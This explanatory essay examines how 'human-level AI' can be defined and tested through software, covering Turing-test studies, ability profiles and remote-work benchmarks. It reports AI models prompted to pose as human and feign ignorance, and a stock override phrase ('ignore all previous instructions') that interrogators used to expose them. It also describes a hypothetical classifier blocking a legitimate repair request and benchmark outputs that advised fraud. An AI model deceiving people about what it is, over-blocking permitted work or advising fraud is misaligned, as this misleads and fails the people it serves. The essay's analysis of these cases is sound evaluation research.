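# Defining human-level AI by what it can do through software, and for whom

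## What has to be fixed before "human-level AI" can be tested?

Human-level AI means an artificial intelligence system that does at least as well as a chosen human standard across a wide range of tasks. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) often means much the same thing. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*).

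Neither term has an agreed test, and people's answers change with the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but of "full automation of labor" only by 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, and describe AGI as a family of related concepts. They add that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people who use the same definition and data still reach different conclusions.

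Under one proposal, a system is human-level if people who can reach it only through software find that it does at least as well as a person they can reach only that way. "Software" here covers text, voice, images, files, a shared screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Many employers already know some of their staff only through software.

### Bridgman's idea

The proposal attempts an operational definition, which names the procedure and the result that decide whether a term applies. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, whose laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), all the known gauges broke down at such pressures, and Bridgman had to work out what a pressure reading could mean there. In 1927 he argued that a concept amounts to the set of operations by which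 people measure it. His main example was length, which a ruler measures for a table and the travel time of light measures for the distance to the moon. Bridgman considered these strictly two concepts, and scientists could keep one name for both only as long as the methods agreed wherever both worked. Philosophers later rejected the strong form of the doctrine because, if the test is the concept, nobody can ask whether the test is a good one. A modest form survives in psychology, where researchers treat an operational definition as a provisional statement of what will count as evidence.

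Both parts of that history apply to human-level AI. If two laboratories compare AI with different people on different tasks, they are measuring different things under the same name, and their verdicts may disagree. Even when a system passes a well-specified test, it may still be unclear whether the test measured what people had in mind.

### Why the interface hides the body

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described an imitation game in which an interrogator uses a teleprinter to question unseen players in another room. He said that limiting communication to this channel drew "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw no reason to penalize a machine for failing in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

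Testing the machine and the person through the same software channel makes the comparison better controlled, because an evaluator has the same kind of evidence about each: the messages they send, the files they finish and the state of the screen. The evaluator doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct from the machine for lacking hands.

People and AI systems can use the same channel under different conditions. People read with their eyes and must pick letters and words out of an image. Current AI systems usually take in text directly, which Burnell and colleagues call an "easier" version of reading. They say that, at a minimum, an AGI should understand a text as well as a person who sees it on a page. Access to tools can also change what a test measures. A quiz on historical events tests the memory of a person without internet access, but only the search ability of a machine with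 web search. Burnell and colleagues therefore want the human participants to have whatever tools the AI system will use.

### Six things to fix

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The research project AI Impacts (2014) gives a longer list of ambiguities, covering running costs, which human characteristics matter, what counts as reproducing them, how much of human behaviour the AI must reproduce, and the conditions under which it is available. For a system behind a software interface, six choices have to be fixed.

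| What to fix | One way to fix it |
|---|---|
| Reference human | The median adult who finished secondary school |
| Tasks | A random sample of 200 assignments from a marketplace for remote work |
| Interface | Shared screen, keyboard, mouse and web search for both sides; no telephone |
| Time and cost | The same deadline and the same budget as the person |
| Share and quality | Work at least as good, in the eyes of blind graders, on 90% of the tasks |
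| Version and access | The service on public sale on a stated date, at the standard price |

A change in any row can change the verdict. Aguilera Briones tested this with a stylised claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a full profile of mental abilities or on efficiency in learning new skills. Economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The exercise used evidence from 2024 and 2025, and one author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure its size.

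Even a technical label can hide choices about what is required of a system. AI Impacts reports that the expert surveys define high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Sarma and colleagues use that definition in their summary, but under the same label, their chapter on definitions requires only that a system match or beat a typical person in "most human professions". The second definition replaces every task with most professions and drops the condition on cost, so Bridgman would have wanted the two to have different names.

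A test of "human-level AI" has to specify which humans the AI is compared with, and proposals differ. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks call for knowledge that people usually build up at school. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult. Another definition in the RAND review uses the best human professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks as the standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human" supplies no reference point. On this view, even a fixed sample would not help, because human skill fits a narrow range of tasks and is not general in any formal sense. "Human-level" would then be a sociological comparison and could not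 serve as the basis for a theory.

That complaint may well be right about theory, but it does little to weaken a test, because an operational definition only offers a comparison with particular people on particular tasks. It does mean that we can't infer that a system can solve problems in general from the fact that it did as well as these people on these tasks.

A test of human-level AI has to specify which tasks the machine must do. AI Impacts notes that people commonly require the economically valuable skills of a person, but sometimes mean something much narrower, such as skill at AI research. Hardly anyone requires the machine to look like a human. Humans also have an advantage at some tasks just because they are human. Respondents to the expert surveys are told to ignore that advantage, and the example given is being accepted as a jury member.

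A test of human-level AI has to specify how much the system may cost to run and how long it may take. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level, and common usage allows either answer. Someone who wants to know how the public will react to such a machine, or whether it would acquire resources illicitly, should count it as human-level "at any cost". For questions about wages and economic growth, the relevant standard is human-level "at human cost", because an employer will not replace a clerk with something more expensive. Speed also affects how useful a system is. Burnell and colleagues observe that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. They do not treat speed as a purely mental ability, since hardware and networks affect it, but they want evaluators to measure it everywhere.

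A test has to fix how well AI must do each task and what share of tasks it must do. AI Impacts illustrates the problem with quality by imagining that AI replaces every hairdresser and gives slightly worse haircuts at a very low price. If the worse haircuts disqualify it, AI could replace all human workers without ever being human-level. If they don't, the standard moves towards "anything a buyer would prefer", which many ordinary machines already meet. Requiring AI to do every task is also a problem, because a few diners who insist on a human waiter would be enough to keep it from counting as human-level.

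A definition based on "at least half" of people also has to specify whether a system must beat half of them on each ability separately or beat the same half on every ability, which is a much harder standard. Burnell and colleagues score a system against the human sample on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They take one hypothetical system, which beats the human median on all ten, to match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. But it could beat a different half on each faculty. If the ten scores were statistically independent, a system just above every median would outdo a given person on all ten with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Human abilities correlate, so the true share would be larger, but it would reach one half only if the same people fell below the median on every faculty.

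### Model, harness and deployed service

The last row of the table, version and access, requires three terms. The *model* is the trained network. The *harness* is the software that gives the model its inputs, tools and memory during a task. The *deployed service* is the model and harness as offered to users, with safeguards, usage limits and a price.

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an AI service to find out why customers can see each other's orders and to fix the fault. The service checks that her subscription has allowance left. A safeguard classifier, a separate program that can block requests, screens her message for signs of misuse. The harness then combines the provider's standing instructions, her message, a list of the shop's files and a description of the available tools into the model's input. The model returns text, perhaps a command to open the file that handles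 orders. The harness runs the command and returns the file's contents to the model, and this continues until the model has written a fix and the harness has run it on a test copy of the shop. The service screens the answer before showing it to the owner.

She can end up without a repair for several reasons. The model may miss the fault. The harness may have no tool for running the shop's code, so even a capable model has to guess. The classifier may flag a question about other people's orders as an attempted break-in and stop a request that the model and harness could have handled. But a researcher who tested the same model with every tool and no classifier would record a failure only where the model missed the fault.

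Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose its inner workings, its parts may not be separable, and testing the bare model reveals little about performance in use. They acknowledge a drawback: the intelligence a tester credits to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This seems tolerable for a comparison with remote workers, who also use computers full of tools. However, a score is incomplete unless the harness is named alongside it.

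Testing the whole system does not establish who can use it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the existence of a capability, which may at first be confined to the company that developed it, from its deployment in widely used products. Legal, regulatory or strategic constraints can delay deployment for some time. AI Impacts asks whether a human-level AI must actually have been built, and whether it must be available in some marketplace, quantity or price range, but leaves both questions open. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists "Focus on Potential, not Deployment" among the paper's six principles. Whether or not deployment should count, a claim about an unreleased model needs different evidence from a claim about a public subscription, so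 a tester has to say which claim is being tested.

### The objection from physical ability

Testing through an interface that hides the body assumes that mental ability can be separated from physical ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in 2026 that the two cannot be cleanly separated. Her objection is plausible because people learn a good deal of what they know about weight, balance and breakage by handling things.

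Lists of the mind's abilities also differ on whether to include physical ones. Burnell and colleagues include motor control in their taxonomy, under the ability to generate outputs. They also mention touch, smell and temperature as senses that could help a system cook or manufacture, but don't discuss them in detail. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical tasks from AGI and assign them to a separate category, "Replacement AI", a system that does almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people.

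The reply to Mitchell is that clients already judge remote translators, bookkeepers and support engineers without seeing them do anything physical. If a worker's bodily experience improves the work, the client receives that improvement through the same interface, and the machine has to match it. For example, someone who has carried sofas may well give better advice on getting one round a tight stairwell, and the test would count that against the machine. So the machine can take the test without a body, but it is still tested on what people learn from physical experience.

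This doesn't refute Mitchell's point about the nature of intelligence, and it limits what passing the test can show. The comparison covers only work that a person could also do remotely. It excludes a support engineer's trip to inspect cabling and a bookkeeper's sorting of paper receipts at a client's home. AI Impacts describes human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. Passing a test conducted through software supports a narrower claim, about only the part of human work that can already be done remotely.

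## Can an examination show that a machine is human-level?

The best-known examination through a software interface is Turing's imitation game. An interrogator questions two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and has to decide which is the human. Each witness tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably identify the human.

People often quote a pass mark of five minutes' questioning and a 70% chance of a correct verdict, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures come from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from the test itself. Turing left many practical details open. Jones and Bergen (2026) note in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that he did not say who the interrogators should be, how much the players should know about one another, or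 what incentive they should have. In some passages of Turing's paper, both the man and the machine pretend to be women, so both witnesses have to deceive.

### Playing the game with language models

Jones and Bergen ran the game with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator had two chats side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and could send messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the witness who seemed human. An interrogator who can't tell the two apart will choose the machine half the time, so a perfect imitation would score 50%.

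Three of the AI witnesses were large language models, which generate text after training on huge collections of writing. These were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had a "persona" prompt, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In others, their prompt contained only the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human and some background, such as recent news.

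| AI witness | Chosen as human by undergraduates (5 min) | By Prolific participants (5 min) | By Prolific participants (15 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

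Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at telling it from a human. Random guessing would produce the same result, so they also tested ELIZA and confirmed that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. By this rule, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed when given the persona prompt.

Games in the first two studies lasted only five minutes, and the median game contained eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study with 15-minute games, in which the median conversation had 22 messages. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. GPT-5 passed, and LLaMa passed again, so lack of time does not explain the earlier results.

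Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because language models train on far less Finnish than English. In May 2026, 36 people played a three-party game with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers showed ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that human players received and had it write its own role instructions, so the result did not depend on a persona invented by a researcher. They added one rule, that each answer should be about as long as the human's. Seventeen judges identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. That is very close to chance, but with only 36 verdicts, the same result would be unsurprising if nearly two judges in three could identify the human.

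Other formats have been harder for machines. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged whether the others were human, and participants only sometimes mistook a model for a person. Speech gives judges more evidence. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 84% of spoken human–machine dialogues correctly, although they also misjudged 30% of the dialogues between two people. Text and voice are both part of the software interface, so a machine that passes in one still has to be tested in the other.

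Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions, has specified a much stricter version, a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The conversation lasts at least two hours. The judges and the human witnesses all have expert knowledge of AI and of the ways it fails, and all of them try to expose the machine. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, for example, it only has to seem more human than one of them, so it passes if at least half the judges name a person as their best guess for the machine.

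Jones and Bergen's data give mixed evidence on how much expert judges would help tell machines from people. Their most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried either tactic, though an expert presumably would. But interrogators who reported knowing more about language models did no better than the rest. In October 2025, the median forecast for the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029.

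### Fooling a judge and matching a person

A machine can fool people without being able to do what they can do. Across both five-minute studies, interrogators chose ELIZA over a real person in 23% of games and chose GPT-4o over one in 21%. Their scores were about equal, even though GPT-4o can summarise a contract or correct a computer program and ELIZA can do neither. Removing the persona prompt cut GPT-4.5's score from 73% to 36%. The model was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from how it presented itself.

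Jones and Bergen argue that a model that needs a prompt still passes, since every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is a fair defence of the result as evidence about imitation. However, Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take.

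Most interrogators did not test the abilities that an employer would pay for. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To explain their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style. Style misled judges in the Finnish study, where those who relied on language, especially on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, were wrong more often than right.

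GPT-4.5's 73% is also well above the 50% that a perfect imitation would score. An interrogator who knew this in advance could have chosen the witness who seemed less human and been right in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so a successful machine may seem more human than most of them. On their account, the game measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human and avoids matching their idea of an AI.

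A machine can fail a test of whether it seems human by answering too quickly or too well. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a 2023 review of comparisons between brains and artificial networks, observes that ChatGPT may not appear human because it replies too quickly and makes too few spelling and grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen delayed each AI message based on its length and the length of the previous message. Their interrogators were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something any AI should know, so a model that does know it has to pretend not to.

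Turing did not want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty contest, but interrogators who look for human weaknesses penalise it for being better than a person at the work. Someone hiring remotely would want the opposite. A client who needs the accounts by Friday has no reason to complain if they arrive on Tuesday without a mistake.

Passing is still evidence of some competence. Segersven and Henttonen argue that talking convincingly as a member of a community takes more competence than critics of the test think. They cite an earlier game among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or training discipline. Jones and Bergen conclude that current models could replace people unnoticed in the parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations. For longer or more technical work, an examiner has to look at the quality of the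 answers.

In one proposed test of "human–machine intelligence parity", the machine does not have to pretend to be human. Three expert interviewers put the same questions to the machine and to three graduate students from the top 25 research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The examination lasts two hours and can use text, images and speech. Everyone may use the internet, but nobody may consult another person. The interviewers choose questions that favour the humans, and a third party marks the answers without knowing who gave them. The machine passes if it outscores at least two of the three students.

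Speed and knowledge now help the machine. But the reference humans are far from typical, and two hours of questions cannot show whether the machine could work on a project for a month. The result also depends heavily on which questions the interviewers choose, because they are looking for weaknesses and need not cover the range of ordinary work.

Forecasters have been more confident about this examination than about long interrogation by experts. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is about a bet on the imitation game between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass that test before 2030, and a 96% chance that one would reach parity with the graduate students before 2040.

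### A profile of abilities

A machine could pass the parity test on total marks while failing every question of one type. A profile would show the gap, because it reports performance on each type of task separately.

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues give each system one of the performance levels below. They separate narrow systems, which reach their level on a clearly defined set of tasks, from general ones, which reach it across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

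| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman but narrow. The September 2023 version of ChatGPT counts as general but only Emerging. It was Competent at writing short essays and simple code, but not at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. The general rating depends on performance on most tasks, so a few strong results do not raise it.

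The percentiles rank a system only against people who have the skill in question. For English writing, for instance, those are adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible for each task, but it means a "Competent AGI" has to match the median accountant, translator and programmer at once, which few if any individuals could do.

Morris and colleagues do not settle how many tasks a system must pass. Their definition of Competent AGI says "most cognitive tasks", which could mean anything over half. When they discuss testing, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and leave the exact number to further research. A system that reached the level of the median skilled adult on 120 of an examination's 200 tasks would qualify if the threshold were a simple majority but fail if it were 90%.

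Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory, such as learning a new skill. Otherwise, a system might pass 95% of an examination and fail every task that involves learning. They suggest that testers keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do. A tester could then challenge a rating by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Once the remaining failures are rare and specialised enough, Morris and colleagues would treat the system as general for practical purposes.

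*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists ten abilities, each worth 10% of a total score, and defines AGI as a score of 100%. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived largely from statistical analysis of test results.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
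| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip using only the direct flights available | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
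| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are for two older models, so they are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The method can still be applied to newer ones. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and let graders use the best tests available, and they accept that graders may arrive at different totals.

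GPT-5's total of 57% is an average. On a scale where full marks for an ability are 100, it is

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57.

A system that scored 57 on every ability would have the same average, although it would be worse at mathematics and far better at remembering. Suppose a later model gets full marks on everything except long-term memory storage, where it still scores zero. It could not remember what a client told it last week, even though its average of (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 looks close to human-level. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same example, compare the result to amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

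The minimum, the system's score on its weakest ability, would reveal this problem, because the hypothetical model has an average of 90 but a minimum of 0. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 also both have minimums of 0, so the minimum shows no progress between them, even though GPT-5 is much better at reading, mathematics and reasoning. The average is more useful for tracking progress, and the minimum for finding a weakness that could stop a system from doing a job.

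A strict minimum would also rate some people too low. A deaf adult might score close to zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks human-level intelligence. A missing ability matters when a particular job needs it. A system without long-term memory could translate a one-page letter well, but it would struggle to keep a company's books for a year.

The average depends on the weights, too. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 51%. Leaving storage out would raise it to about 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to prioritize breadth, and they acknowledge that other choices would be reasonable. They say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list. Many well-educated adults would presumably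 score lower.

It is less clear how to treat a system that makes up for a missing ability with tools. Developers can put a long record of past work into the model's input each time it runs, or let it search for facts that it can't recall reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses. Long inputs take a lot of computation, and in their view the method fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

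This objection is only partly convincing for a comparison through software. People also keep notes and look things up, and a client who gets the right answer may not care where it came from. If the notes fail after several weeks, though, the client will see it in the work. An examination therefore has to last long enough to reveal such failures, or its results will overstate how well the workaround works.

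### Learning something new

A further weakness of a profile made of familiar tasks is that a model may have practised them in training. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to guard against this. ARC Prize, an organisation that measures progress towards systems that learn new skills efficiently, goes further with its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, whose tasks are much like strange computer games. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an AI agent enters an unfamiliar interactive environment with no instructions in ordinary language, and has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions.

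ARC Prize compares the number of actions an agent takes with a median human baseline. This comparison is informative because a player who tries everything may eventually succeed but will waste many moves. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model whose release in September 2026 prompted claims that AGI had arrived, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The count covers only actions, so a system could use fewer than the median person and still take longer or cost more.

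Astra's score depended heavily on its harness. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is neutral between providers, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve reasoning state between requests. A gap this large is plausible because an agent must discover the task's rules over many moves, and if it loses its earlier reasoning between requests, it may have to work out the same things again.

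The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, because it treats them all the same. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player remembers the reason for the last move. But users can expect the performance measured with the adapter only if the service they use manages context in the same way. Morris and colleagues saw a similar gap in the image generator DALL-E 2, which they rated Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users found it too hard to write prompts that produced its best images.

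A claim about Astra therefore has to specify the harness as well as the model. AGI Society reports the 96% figure for actions without specifying the harness, so a reader can't tell whether it came from the same harness as the 62.7% score or the 99.9% score.

Results from one model can also be wrongly credited to another. In its comparison of Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, AGI Society marks the imitation game "Prior GPT evidence" because the results come from earlier models. It makes the same distinction for OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a more capable internal model generated the proof and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. AGI Society points out that when abilities are spread across several systems, no single system necessarily has them all.

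ARC Prize cautions that a score at or near the maximum on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is not proof of AGI. The benchmark concentrates on learning in unfamiliar environments, and a human-level system would need many other abilities. *A Definition of AGI* counts the abstract reasoning that ARC Prize's benchmarks target as part of on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth only 10% of the total score. Working out a new game today also doesn't show that a system will remember the rules next week, which would depend on long-term memory storage.

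## Can a machine do the work a person does at a computer?

An employer who needs a bookkeeper will judge a machine by how well it keeps the accounts. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs pass, in his words quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, if they can "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Until then, the fraction of those jobs they can do measures progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) presents this test as harder than the "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

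Nilsson's test included physical jobs as well as office work. In lecture slides, he listed housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper alongside receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. A version of the test limited to software has to leave out the cleaner and the roofer's helper.

He also wrote that human-level AI would imply the automation of "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", a line the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes. Doing most tasks is a weaker requirement than doing most jobs. A receptionist books appointments, answers routine calls and calms angry visitors. A machine that handled only the bookings and calls might do most of the tasks, but the employer would still need a receptionist to deal with the angry visitors.

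OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only equalled people would not meet this definition, nor would one that needed an expert to supervise each step. Sarma and colleagues describe their definition as similar, but it requires only work "at or above human level", and they emphasise measurable performance on tasks over the autonomous pursuit of goals. Neither definition specifies whether to count work by tasks, jobs, hours or wages.

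The remote-worker standard applies the software-only comparison to a job. An employer hires, briefs and pays the machine online, as they would a person, and the machine meets the standard if its work is at least as good. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* asks whether AI can "hold down a job". Besides completing assignments, an employee has to ask when a brief is unclear, remember what the team decided last month and admit mistakes.

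### Nobody can do half of all jobs

One objection to definitions that refer to most jobs or most work is that no person can do half of all jobs, let alone do them better than the people who hold them. A machine could therefore match any individual and still not meet such a definition.

Some people dispute the premise, arguing that many jobs, such as cashier or assembly-line worker, don't take long to learn, so an adult who spoke every language could perhaps do more than half of all jobs after a few weeks' training for each. Whether that is true depends on whether we count workers or occupations. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in ten occupations, and 60 of the workers are cashiers. Someone who can learn only to be a cashier can do the jobs of 60% of the workers but only 10% of the occupations.

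A better reply is to set the standard job by job. If we compare the machine's bookkeeping with a bookkeeper's and its translations with a translator's, no single comparison requires more than a human can do. The result is the share of jobs in which the machine meets the standard, as Nilsson suggested, and we can report it without deciding what share counts as "human-level".

This fixes the comparison but leaves the pass mark too high, because a machine that passes in most jobs has matched a workforce, which is a much larger achievement than matching a person. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Remote Labor Index*, contrasting the well-educated individual in *A Definition of AGI* with the remote economy, which combines the skills of many specialists. Individual people are general mainly in that they could have learned a different job. To test a machine for that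 ability, an employer would have to give it the same training as a new recruit and see how it does.

### GDPval: one assignment at a time

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professionals on office assignments. The OpenAI researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From these sectors they chose 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

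Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client. The model gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet, and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

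The published results cover 220 of the tasks. For each task, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, one from a professional and at least one from a model. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. Experts therefore preferred the model's work more than twice as often as the human's. Because the humans were experienced professionals, the model performed above human level on these assignments. A small part of the gain may be an artefact, because about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that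 has now passed, and a newer model can look up what happened.

OpenAI reportedly published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra at its launch. AGI Society lists none among OpenAI's results for the model, but its list is only a selection, so the reports remain unconfirmed.

A win rate also treats all losses alike. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, they thought the model had done better than the professional. Experts agreed only 71% of the time, so small differences between scores mean little.

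Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model saves if an expert checks its work. Let H be the time the expert needs to do the task alone, M the model's time, R the time for the review and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. An expert who tries the model once, and does the task from scratch if the result falls short, can expect to spend

M + R + (1 − w)H.

On average, the expert took 404 minutes to do a task alone (H) and 109 minutes to review the model's work (R). GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the expert, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39%. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times faster than working alone. If the model's work were always good enough, the expert would still be only about 3.6 times faster, because the review would take nearly two hours. The estimate somewhat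 understates the benefit of using the model, since it ignores the time supervisors often spend reviewing human work.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

A freelancer's client usually wants a finished product. To build the Remote Labor Index (RLI), Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected real projects, mainly from experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. They kept 240, each with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include product animations, floor plans, logos and data visualisations. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633.

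Three evaluators compare the machine's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The researchers had tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The automation rate is the share of projects where the machine's work is acceptable and satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's.

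This human baseline is stricter than it looks, because the researchers kept only projects with good finished work, so every professional in the comparison succeeded. If a client hired a new freelancer for each of the 240 briefs, some would presumably deliver late or badly, and the average score would be below 100%.

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It succeeded on six projects, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so its successes were mostly on cheap projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the machines' deliverables and missing parts in 36%. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

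The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also lists 15.8% for Fable 5, and has no entry for GPT-6 Astra. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give 16.1% for Fable 5.

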